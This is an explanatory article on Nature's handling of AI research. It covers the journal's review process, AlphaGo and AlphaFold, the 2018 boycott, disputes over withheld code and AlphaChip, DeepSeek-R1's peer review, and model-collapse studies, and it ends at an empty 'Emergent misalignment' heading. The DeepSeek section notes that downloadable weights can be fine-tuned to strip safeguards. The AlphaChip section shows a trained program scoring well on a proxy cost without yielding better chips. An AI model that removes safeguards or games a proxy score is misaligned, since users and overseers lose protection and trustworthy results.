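# Nature's role in AI research and the AI risk debate

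## What Nature publishes and how it became a venue for AI research

Nature is a weekly science journal that the astronomer Norman Lockyer and the publisher Alexander Macmillan started in Britain in 1869. Springer Nature publishes it today. It covers all the natural sciences, and researchers cited its papers more than a million times in 2025, according to *Springer Nature publishes the world's three most-cited journals* (2026), a company press release. The journal has published the papers behind some of the best-known results in artificial intelligence (AI). Its reporters also cover AI research and the companies that do it, and its editors take positions on AI's risks. When a newspaper attributes a claim about AI to Nature, the claim may therefore come from a research team, a reporter, an outside commentator or the journal's editors.

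### Journalism, opinion and research

Nature employs reporters as well as research editors. As editor-in-chief, Skipper (2021) wrote in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* that she was proud of Nature's role as "a science news journal" with a global news team. That team produces news stories and news features, which are longer reported articles. Outside authors write Comments, signed opinion articles that express only their own views.

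Nature's editorials are unsigned and state the journal's own opinion. In *Editorials*, an article in The Scientist from about 2010, Grant asked Philip Campbell, then Nature's editor-in-chief, why the journal still left them unsigned when most large journals no longer did. Campbell replied that the editorials represent "the voice of the publication". Science, Nature's closest competitor, treats its editorials as the views of whoever signed them. Caleb Alexander, a physician who had argued for signatures, told Grant that readers tend to give an unsigned editorial undue authority. A Nature editorial on AI risk therefore commits the whole journal to a position and names no author whose expertise readers could check.

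In Nature's research half, an Article reports original research, a Review surveys a field, and a Perspective argues for a particular view of a field. A Matters Arising is a criticism of a paper that Nature has published, usually with a reply from the paper's authors. All four go through peer review, in which outside experts (referees) examine a text before the journal accepts it.

### The path of a paper

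A submission goes first to an editor on Nature's staff, a former researcher who now edits full time. Unlike many journals, Nature has no board of working academics to make decisions. *Harnessing the power of Nature*, an older Times Higher Education profile, reported that Nature's 25 professional editors made all the decisions. The editor asks whether the work is new and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. According to Skipper, a paper must also have outstanding scientific importance and interest readers across many disciplines.

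Most manuscripts never reach outside referees. *Inside Nature* (2022), a Springer Nature fact sheet, gives combined figures for Nature and its sister journals, such as Nature Medicine. In 2021 their editors assessed 67,380 manuscripts, sent 10,165 (about 15%) to referees and accepted 4,477.

For the rest, the editor typically picks two or three referees who together can judge all of the methods, or more if the paper spans several disciplines. The authors revise the paper and the referees review it again, which sometimes raises new questions. Skipper says several rounds are normal. The editor considers the referees' advice and makes the decision.

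Until recently, outsiders saw almost nothing of these exchanges. From 2020, Nature let authors choose to publish them. *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard* (2025) announced that publication would be standard for research papers submitted from 16 June 2025. The reports appear only if the journal accepts the paper, and referees stay anonymous unless they choose otherwise. In June 2026, Nature also opened Registered Reports to all its disciplines. *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026) explains that researchers can submit their question and methods before they collect any data, and the journal can commit in principle to publishing whatever they find.

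An accepted paper then enters the press system. Springer Nature's *Information for press and public information officers* sets out the rules. Registered journalists get the full text and the authors' contact details about a week ahead, under an embargo that bars them from publishing before a fixed time. Journalists who break the embargo can lose their access. The company argues that the embargo lets reporters read the final version and consult independent researchers before they write. It also leads many news outlets to run the same story at the same hour, which suits an author with something to announce.

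Some papers appear with a News & Views article, a short commentary by an expert. Under Nature's guidelines, these articles should be 800 to 900 words long, "communicate a sense of excitement" and evaluate the research critically. Outside critics can respond in a Matters Arising only after the paper is published.

### Why AI researchers usually publish elsewhere

Most AI researchers use quicker routes to publication than Nature. They post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, usually on the free server arXiv, and submit to conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, which charge nothing to publish or read a paper. Hutson (2018), in *Boycott highlights AI's publishing rebellion*, traced these habits to the hacker culture from which computer science grew. According to The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018), researchers also publish this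 way because results improve so fast that a team that waits may find a rival has published first.

Fast publication lets through careless work. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a firm supporter of free access, told The Register that arXiv held a "huge amount of slapdash work". Conferences do review the papers they accept, and some do so more openly than Nature. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, 2025) describes venues where anyone can follow the reviews during the process.

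Nature allows preprints, and under its press rules, posting one does not count as prior publication. An AI team can therefore post a preprint as usual and also publish in Nature, though this takes a lot of extra time. The main benefit is reaching readers outside computer science.

### From "Deep learning" to AlphaFold

In May 2015 Nature published *Deep Learning*, a nine-page Review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who had spent decades working on neural networks. These are programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. The Review explained to scientists in other fields how networks with many layers learn, and said that this method now led in speech recognition, image recognition and much else. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a more abstract representation, so an image network might detect edges, then parts, then whole objects.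 An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, and the training procedure adjusts the connections accordingly. The Review reported no new experiments. The same issue carried a Comment on the ethics of AI.

The experimental results came largely from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Its first landmark paper in the journal, in February 2015, described the deep Q-network (DQN), a single program design that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, followed in January 2016. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without studying human games and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. AlphaStar (2019) placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players of the strategy game StarCraft II.

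AlphaFold 2, published in Nature in July 2021, applied AI to biology rather than games. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind test, it placed protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to David Baker for computational protein design.

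These papers fit Nature's selection rule because a biologist or a physicist can see why a win at Go or an accurate protein structure matters without knowing how the network works. It is harder to show such readers why an advance in method matters, and most of those advances were published elsewhere. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, appeared as a preprint and at a conference. Nature's list of AI landmarks is therefore a good record of when other scientists took notice of the field, but it leaves out most of the advances in method.

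Chatbots brought new vocabulary into the journal. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Misalignment is AI behaviour that conflicts with what the system's developers or users intend. Nature's later AI papers include one on AlphaFold 3 (2024), the successor to the biology model AlphaFold 2, and one on DeepSeek-R1 (2025), an LLM.

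### AlphaGo in detail

Go is hard for computers because a player typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, which creates more continuations than any machine can search. It is also hard to tell from a half-finished board who is ahead. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used a different kind of neural network for each problem.

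A policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a board position. The team first trained one on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself and reinforcing the choices that led to wins. A value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, because positions from the same game are so similar that the network had tended to memorise outcomes when trained on them.

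AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position as branches. In each simulated game the program repeatedly picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. At first the program favors moves with a high P. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q. When the program reaches a new position at the end of a branch, it scores the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast game played to the finish. It passes that score back up the branch. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

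The self-play version of the policy network was the stronger player, but the search unexpectedly worked better with probabilities from the version trained only on human games. The team guessed that this was because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore.

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0. AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a human professional at full-sized Go, and the researchers noted that people had expected this to take at least another decade.

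The match took place in October 2015, but DeepMind announced it only when the paper came out in late January 2016. Because DeepMind published in Nature instead of just issuing a press release, referees had examined the method before the public heard the claim. The paper included the training procedure, the search formula and the moves of all five games, so Go players could judge the quality of play for themselves. Nature also put the work on its cover and ran a news story by one of its own reporters.

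Peer review could not establish how well AlphaGo would play against the best players. Fan Hui was a professional but ranked well below them, and outsiders had no copy of the program to test. A public match settled the question in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by 4 games to 1.

### The boycott of Nature Machine Intelligence

Springer Nature next planned a journal for the field, Nature Machine Intelligence, which was to start in January 2019 and charge readers a subscription. On 28 April 2018 Dietterich released a petition whose signers promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) counted 2,160 signatures by the morning of 1 May, and Hutson counted about 3,000 by 15 May. According to a reader's comment under the Retraction Watch report,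 the signers included Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who wrote the 2015 Review. The Register's sources said 23 signers were from DeepMind.

Machine learning researchers had already protested against subscription publishing in 2001, when forty of them resigned from the editorial board of the journal Machine Learning in support of a free one, the Journal of Machine Learning Research. *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper by an open-research group, calls the resignation a watershed. Dietterich argued from the same principle in 2018. Universities and other employers already pay academics to write and review papers, so he saw no reason why they should pay again to read them. Subscriptions also shut out students and poorer universities. The petition rejected author fees too, because they shut out researchers who cannot pay them.

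Others worried more about the Nature name. Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, told Times Higher Education (*Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field*, 2018) that Nature "plays an outsized role" in career decisions in other disciplines. He also mentioned a long-standing complaint that its journals favour "flashy" articles about early-stage work. The same article quoted a Springer Nature investor prospectus that described the company's brands as a means to charge authors premium fees.

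The publisher replied that the new journal could "co-exist" with free outlets and would connect AI with other disciplines. It said that it supported preprints and that subscribers could share view-only copies through links. Its spokesperson told Retraction Watch that selective journals are expensive to run and that spreading the cost among many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. Gizmodo also reported that the company offered open-access alternatives, but some of these charge authors, which the petition had already ruled out.

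The cost argument has some force, because if the Nature journals assess about fifteen manuscripts for each one they accept, a fee on accepted papers has to cover the work on the other fourteen. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, applauded the boycott as principled but doubted that journals could operate at no cost. "Systematic quality control is labor-intensive", he said in remarks from Science reproduced in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018). Yet the Journal of Machine Learning Research had by then run for 17 years without charging anyone, because academics did the editing that Nature pays staff to do. The disagreement was largely over whether full-time editors add enough to justify their salaries.

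Dietterich had hoped that the publisher would make Nature Machine Intelligence free or give it up, but the publisher launched it on schedule and did not make it free. By 2021 its impact factor, the standard measure of citations per paper, was about 26, the highest of 144 AI journals. In 2018 one of the signers had remarked that no journal in the field had an impact factor of 10 or more. Authors can now pay to make a paper free to read, and according to LetPub, a company that keeps a database of journals, about 38% of the journal's roughly 154 papers a year are published this way. The largest machine-learning conferences each accept thousands of papers.

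## How Nature reviews AI papers: withheld code, disputed results and DeepSeek-R1

Referees judge an AI paper from its description of the method, its tables of results and, if the authors agree to share them, its code and data. A careful referee can tell from the text whether a comparison with rival methods looks fair and whether the conclusions go further than the results. Checking that the results are right requires running the system again, which takes the code, the training data and a lot of computing power. When the authors work for a large technology company, the company usually holds all three.

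Nature's policy requires authors to make their data and code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". Authors can declare restrictions when they submit, and the editors decide whether to accept them. Four company papers published between 2020 and 2025 show how the editors have used that discretion.

### Breast-cancer screening

In January 2020 McKinney and colleagues at Google Health described a system for detecting cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). They reported that it outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked on patients from populations outside its training data. They did not release the code, which they said had too many links to Google's internal tools and hardware.

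More than twenty academics sent Nature a criticism within about a month, and the journal published it as a Matters Arising in October. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) argued that the written description could not replace the code because it left out settings that anyone rebuilding the system would need. The system combined three networks, which examined lesions, breasts and whole cases. Google's paper gave the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network, for only one of them. It also left out the settings Google used to randomly alter the training images.

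The critics accepted that patients' scans might have to stay private. They wrote that Google could then release the system's predictions with the correct diagnoses, so that statisticians could recheck the accuracy figures. It could also let a few independent investigators examine the data. Without such steps, they considered the paper "a promotion of a closed technology".

Google Health's reply appeared alongside. The team supplied the missing settings in an addendum and pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to the larger of its two datasets, a British image collection. The other dataset belonged to an American hospital system, and Google had no right to share it. The team still refused to release its code. It argued that the important components were already public and that the rest was of "scant scientific value" to outsiders. It also kept the trained model private, because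 regulators treat such software as a medical device and because a model's parameters can reveal information about the patients in its training data.

These are reasonable grounds for withholding a model, but they do not answer the critics' most modest request, which was for a list of predictions and diagnoses. Such a list is much less sensitive than a working medical device, and the reply offered only a general caution about sharing anything derived from patient data. Nature published the exchange and the addendum and left the code closed. Researchers could now build something similar, but they could not check the system that produced the published figures. In iStart's *Google’s AI cancer-spotting claims under microscope*, Haibe-Kains warned that journals are vulnerable to AI hype and may lower their standards for it.

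### Google's chip layouts

The longest of the four disputes concerns a June 2021 paper by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google on laying out computer chips. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, and up to millions of much smaller standard cells. Engineers must place the macros so that the wires stay short and no region gets too crowded, which can take a long time.

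Google's program divides the chip into a grid and puts down the macros one at a time. A conventional algorithm then arranges the small cells in clusters around them. Only at this point does the program receive a score. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The score is the negative of a "proxy cost", a quick stand-in for the chip's real quality. With the weights used in the main outside test, the formula is

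cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours the program produced layouts that matched or improved on those of human engineers in power use, performance and area. They also reported that it beat simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early in a run, annealing also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck.

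Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, wrote the News & Views article. According to Nature Asia's press summary, he took Google's use of the layouts in its next AI processors as a sign that the layouts were good enough for large-scale manufacturing. He later became one of the paper's main critics.

The researchers had promised their code on reasonable request, and Google put a version online in January 2022. Two essential parts, which placed the small cells and calculated the cost function, came only as a compiled program that outsiders could run but not read. Google also kept its processor designs private. Kahng's group reconstructed the hidden parts and reported at a conference in 2023 that the method did worse than existing ones. A study inside Google had already found in 2022 that well-implemented simulated annealing beat it. Google dismissed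 a researcher who had criticised the work, and he sued the company.

The chip-design specialist Markov (2023) cross-checked the two sets of results and concluded that Google's method performed worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. He wrote that errors in the conduct, analysis and reporting of the work had substantially undermined the paper's integrity. Kahng retracted his News & Views article. On 20 September 2023 Nature added an editor's note to the paper, warning readers that its performance claims had been "called into question" and that the editors were investigating.

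A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the authors. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reported Google's statement that the investigation had ended in April 2024 and "found entirely in our favor". Markov replied that none of the major concerns had been addressed. Google released a trained version of the program with the addendum and named it AlphaChip.

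Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) argued in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Kahng's group had never run the method as published. They said the group had skipped pre-training, in which the program first trains on other chips, had used far less computing power, may have stopped training too early, and had tested on older types of chip. As evidence for the method, Google cited its use of AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its processors and the method's adoption by the chipmaker MediaTek.

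Kahng's group designed new experiments to address these specific objections. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reported them in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised with results up to November 2025. They started from Google's pre-trained model, added modern chip types, raised the number of parallel data-collecting processes from 26 to 256 and doubled the training Google recommends. On the one test chip Google has made public, their runs scored better than Google's published reference, which suggests they were operating the program correctly.

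Annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine test cases and a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat it in five of six cases. The results for one of these designs, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, show how much the cost of computing differed:

| Method | Total wire length | Power | Resources |
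|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 896 CPU-hours |
| Commercial tool (Cadence) | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human expert | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | under 12 hours |

Cheng and colleagues also found a weakness in the proxy cost, the score used in training. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, it had a rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.40 with the final wire length and less than 0.1 with the two timing measures. A program can therefore improve this score without producing a better chip.

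They could not test AlphaChip on Google's processors, which were the basis for the original claim. Google's use of the layouts shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but not that annealing or a commercial tool would have done worse on the same chips. Patrick Madden, another chip-design researcher, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the dispute by running the public benchmarks itself. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders. The paper remains in the journal with its addendum. AlphaChip's core developers have founded a company, Ricursive, based on the same ideas. The public evidence shows that the method works, but does not support the claim that it beats the alternatives.

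### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in Nature in May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2, but it offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website. The student publication GGR Newsletter reported a limit of ten predictions a day. Users could not freely choose which small molecules to test, although that feature matters most for drug discovery.

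Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper, asked repeatedly for the code but did not receive it, according to a protest letter quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and other scientists sent the letter to Nature on 14 May. They argued that the paper disclosed only about as much as a company announcement should, and that the journal was applying its rules unequally. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reported that more than 1,000 scientists signed the letter.

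The journal explained why it had published the paper without its code in an editorial, Nature's *AlphaFold3* (2024). The editors acknowledged the missing code, the daily limits and the restrictions on drug development. They argued mainly that the private sector funds most of the world's research and much of it is never published, so journals should work with companies to bring more of it into peer review, even if some papers come with restrictions.

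The Fraser Lab, a structural biology group at the University of California, San Francisco, rejected the idea that companies will publish only under special rules. It argued that companies want Nature's approval, so the journal can insist on its usual rules. The lab also said that researchers could not even reproduce the paper's figures with the website.

ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* says that Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief, also appeared to cite biosecurity. The article calls the concern understandable but does not accept it as a reason for the exception. DeepMind had given a commercial reason, saying that the website balanced access for researchers against the company's business interests. Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

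DeepMind soon gave way and promised to release the code within six months, which it did on 11 November 2024. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reproduces part of Nature's news report, sets out the terms. Anyone can download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics can get the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and they have to apply. Without the weights, a user must train the model again before making a prediction, so a drug company still cannot run DeepMind's version on its own molecules.

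The episode weakens the editors' argument. Scientists' objections led DeepMind to release the code after the paper was out, when Nature no longer had any leverage. The journal could probably have obtained the same promise before publication, or at least arranged confidential access for Dunbrack.

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, an LLM that works through problems step by step, along with a preprint. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in Nature in September, and the journal described R1 as the first major LLM to go through formal peer review. By then users had downloaded the model more than 10.9 million times.

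The paper's main finding is that a model can learn to reason better without examples of human reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the procedure. DeepSeek began with V3 Base, an LLM it had already trained, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming tasks with tests. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the required format, but did not grade its reasoning.

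For each problem the model writes a group of answers. The training procedure compares the reward *r* of each answer *i* with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

It then makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1 point each while the others score 0, A is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Because answers are compared within the group, DeepSeek does not need to train a second network to estimate how well the model should have done.

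The first result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek added training stages to make R1, including fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected examples. In the last stage, DeepSeek also used neural networks trained to score answers by human preferences, because helpfulness and harmlessness can't be checked against an answer key.

The model also had to be fairly good from the start, since training cannot reward a correct answer that the model never produces. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if the right answer is among the model's top 15 guesses, training can move it to first place.

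Nature published the referees' reports with the paper, so readers can see what review changed. According to GMT8 Press, the new version contained more technical detail and fewer descriptions of the model in human terms. It also disclosed a training cost of $294,000. That figure, which many headlines repeated, covers only the step from V3 Base to R1. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the base model.

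The referees also asked about the data. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported that DeepSeek told the referees R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek added that the web pages used to train V3 Base might contain some AI-written text by accident. It did not publish the training data, so the referees had to rely on its word.

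Referees objected that the manuscript contained too little about safety testing, including how easily someone could turn the downloadable model into an unsafe one. DeepSeek added a section on its safety tests and compared R1 with rival models.

Nature's accompanying editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), urged other companies to submit their models for peer review. AI companies usually describe their models in technical reports that no independent expert has reviewed, and they choose their own tests. A model may also have seen the test questions during training. Referees can ask about such problems, and the authors must answer before publication. In R1's case, DeepSeek added results on tests released after the model. The editors argued that peer review would reduce hype and that companies can go through it without giving up their secrets. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging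 Face, called the paper "a very welcome precedent" in remarks reprinted by Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek’s R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*. He said that without such public scrutiny, it is hard to tell whether these systems pose risks.

Review improved the paper, but it could not serve as a safety check on the model, which had been public for eight months. Safety tests cover only the requests that testers think of, so a good score does not rule out harmful responses to other requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune R1 to remove its safeguards, and the published results would not apply to the altered copy. Outsiders can at least repeat DeepSeek's tests, because the company released the weights. If a company submitted a paper on a closed model, referees would be unable to repeat its tests, as they were with Google's mammogram system.

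### AI as author and referee

Nature also has to decide what AI may do in its own review process. In January 2023 it ruled that an LLM cannot be an author, because authors must be able to take responsibility for their work, and it told researchers to disclose their use of such tools. Springer Nature asks referees not to upload manuscripts, which are confidential, to generative AI tools and to declare any AI help in their reports. Such rules are hard to enforce. In a survey of about 5,000 researchers, 19% said they had used LLMs to make reviewing faster and easier. The Nature article *The future of peer review requires AI support, not AI bans* (August 2026) argued against banning AI from peer review. In March 2026 Nature had published a paper on The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners. It proposes ideas, runs experiments on machine-learning programs,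 writes up the results and reviews the manuscript. One of its papers had earlier scored well enough with human referees to get into a conference workshop. An editorial published with the Nature paper raised questions about how scientists should use AI in research and where its limits lie, according to the summary on Nature Asia, and in its headline called on institutions, funders and publishers to respond.

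## Research in Nature on how language models go wrong

In June 2024 Nature published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in which Farquhar and colleagues applied an existing measure called semantic entropy. They asked a model the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated widely differing meanings as a sign that the model was making things up. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published that September, Zhou and colleagues found that newer models often gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier ones had avoided. Three other Nature papers trace faults to training data.

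### Model collapse

Developers train LLMs largely on text from the web, and LLMs now write some of that text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each new model learns from the output of the one before. They defined model collapse as a degenerative process in which model-generated data "end up polluting the training set of the next generation". In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare items in the tails of the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

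Suppose a dataset consists of 1,000 random draws, and one kind of item has a 1/1000 probability of appearing in each draw. The chance that the item is missing from the dataset is (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 37%. A model that copies the dataset's frequencies exactly will then give the item a probability of zero, so no later generation can bring it back. If the item is included, it has a similar chance of being lost in the next generation. Common items take longer to disappear, but after enough generations only one kind is left. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the time a word takes to disappear grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text.

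Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of loss statistical approximation error. It comes from the limited size of the sample and would disappear if the sample were infinite. They name two other sources of error. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model is too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure and would remain even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

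Their main theorem concerns Gaussian distributions, or bell curves. Each generation draws a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these for its own curve. Over successive generations, the variance falls to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the distance grows because the mean drifts at random with nothing to pull it back, not because the variance shrinks.

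Suresh and colleagues estimate that the spread reaches zero after roughly *n* generations if each generation has *n* samples. With 1,000 samples, that means about 1,000 generations, far more than any developer trains. The theorem also assumes that each generation learns only from the latest model's output. A misprint in the formula hid this assumption until March 2025, when an *Author Correction* (2025) fixed the error.

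Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. The team then fed the model the training text in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 after each block. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, on which they trained the next generation of the model.

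They ran each of two settings five times. When they kept none of the original data, they reported "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". It is unclear whether these numbers are perplexities or amounts lost. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation, they found only minor degradation. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, performance in the preprint's version of this experiment worsened at first and then levelled off, with perplexity 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Some of the text became absurd. By generation nine, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

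The theory assumes that models generate text by random sampling, but the team's experiment used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favours common text from the start. The generation method can matter a great deal. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, trained seven small models on their own output for three generations. The share of unique four-word sequences fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 when they reused one random seed for every text and every generation, but stayed at 0.98 or above when each text had a separate seed. Beam search does not use random draws in this way, so their finding does not directly explain the Nature result.

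### When collapse happens

Developers have no reason to throw away their old data when they train a new model. Shumailov and colleagues' diagram of the internet shows new data joining the old, yet their theorem and one of their two experimental settings discard the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the old data makes a difference. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories, which served as the "real" data although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the error on test stories rose. When they added the output to the original stories and all the earlier output, the error stayed level or fell.

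The team also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a linear relationship to noisy data. If data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so *n* generations add *n* units. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds only about 1/*i*² units, and the sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

stays below 1.65 however many generations follow. The result depends on keeping the original data permanently. Accumulation was also less effective for models that generate images of faces. It slowed the rise in error without stopping it, and details such as glasses tended to disappear.

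Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, came to a gloomier conclusion about mixtures. They proved, also for regression, that even 1% synthetic data can create a level of error that no amount of extra data removes. When data are plentiful, this extra error is approximately

p² × D,

where *p* is the synthetic share of the training data and *D* measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. At 1%, the extra error is therefore one ten-thousandth of what purely synthetic data would cause. The proof assumes that *D* stays fixed and that *p* does not shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

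The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as error that more data cannot remove. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in the literature. They concluded that public warnings had exaggerated the danger, but that the loss of rare data was real. Their review was not neutral, since Schaeffer and one co-author had worked on the accumulation paper.

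Later theory has narrowed down the conditions for collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that when data accumulate across rounds, with no new real data after the first, models can stay accurate even as the real share approaches zero, if they meet standard statistical assumptions about smoothness. Without those assumptions, models can collapse arbitrarily fast even though the original data remain in the training set.

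Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, let some new real data arrive in each round, but did not let the model know which data were real. For Gaussian distributions, they proved that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

Σ (real share of batch *t*) × (weight of batch *t* in the whole pool) = ∞.

If all batches are the same size, the weight of batch *t* is about 1/*t*. If 5% of every batch is real data, the weighted sum is 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model avoids collapse. If the real share falls as 1/*t*, the sum is finite and the model never fully recovers the truth. Learning also slows once more than half of each new batch is synthetic, so a developer may still gain a lot by filtering out synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the analysis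 to models that train on one another's output. Such a model can avoid collapse even if it learns entirely from synthetic data, provided its sources are stable.

In practice, the type of synthetic text matters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, though for only one generation. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from keywords gave worse results, in line with collapse theory. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on synthetic text that were competitive with open models of similar size. The facts in their training text came from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, so the text still depended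 on human writing.

Developers can also check synthetic data before they use it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had an outside verifier, which could be a person or a stronger model, accept or reject each example. An image model that started with 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of training on its own filtered output, but deteriorated badly without the filter. However, the team proved for linear regression that the trained model eventually converges to the verifier's estimate. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off or reverse.

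The Nature paper was right that a model degrades when it trains only on its predecessor's output. But developers can keep their old data, collect new human text and filter the rest, so the paper did not show that AI text on the web will ruin future models.

### Emergent misalignment

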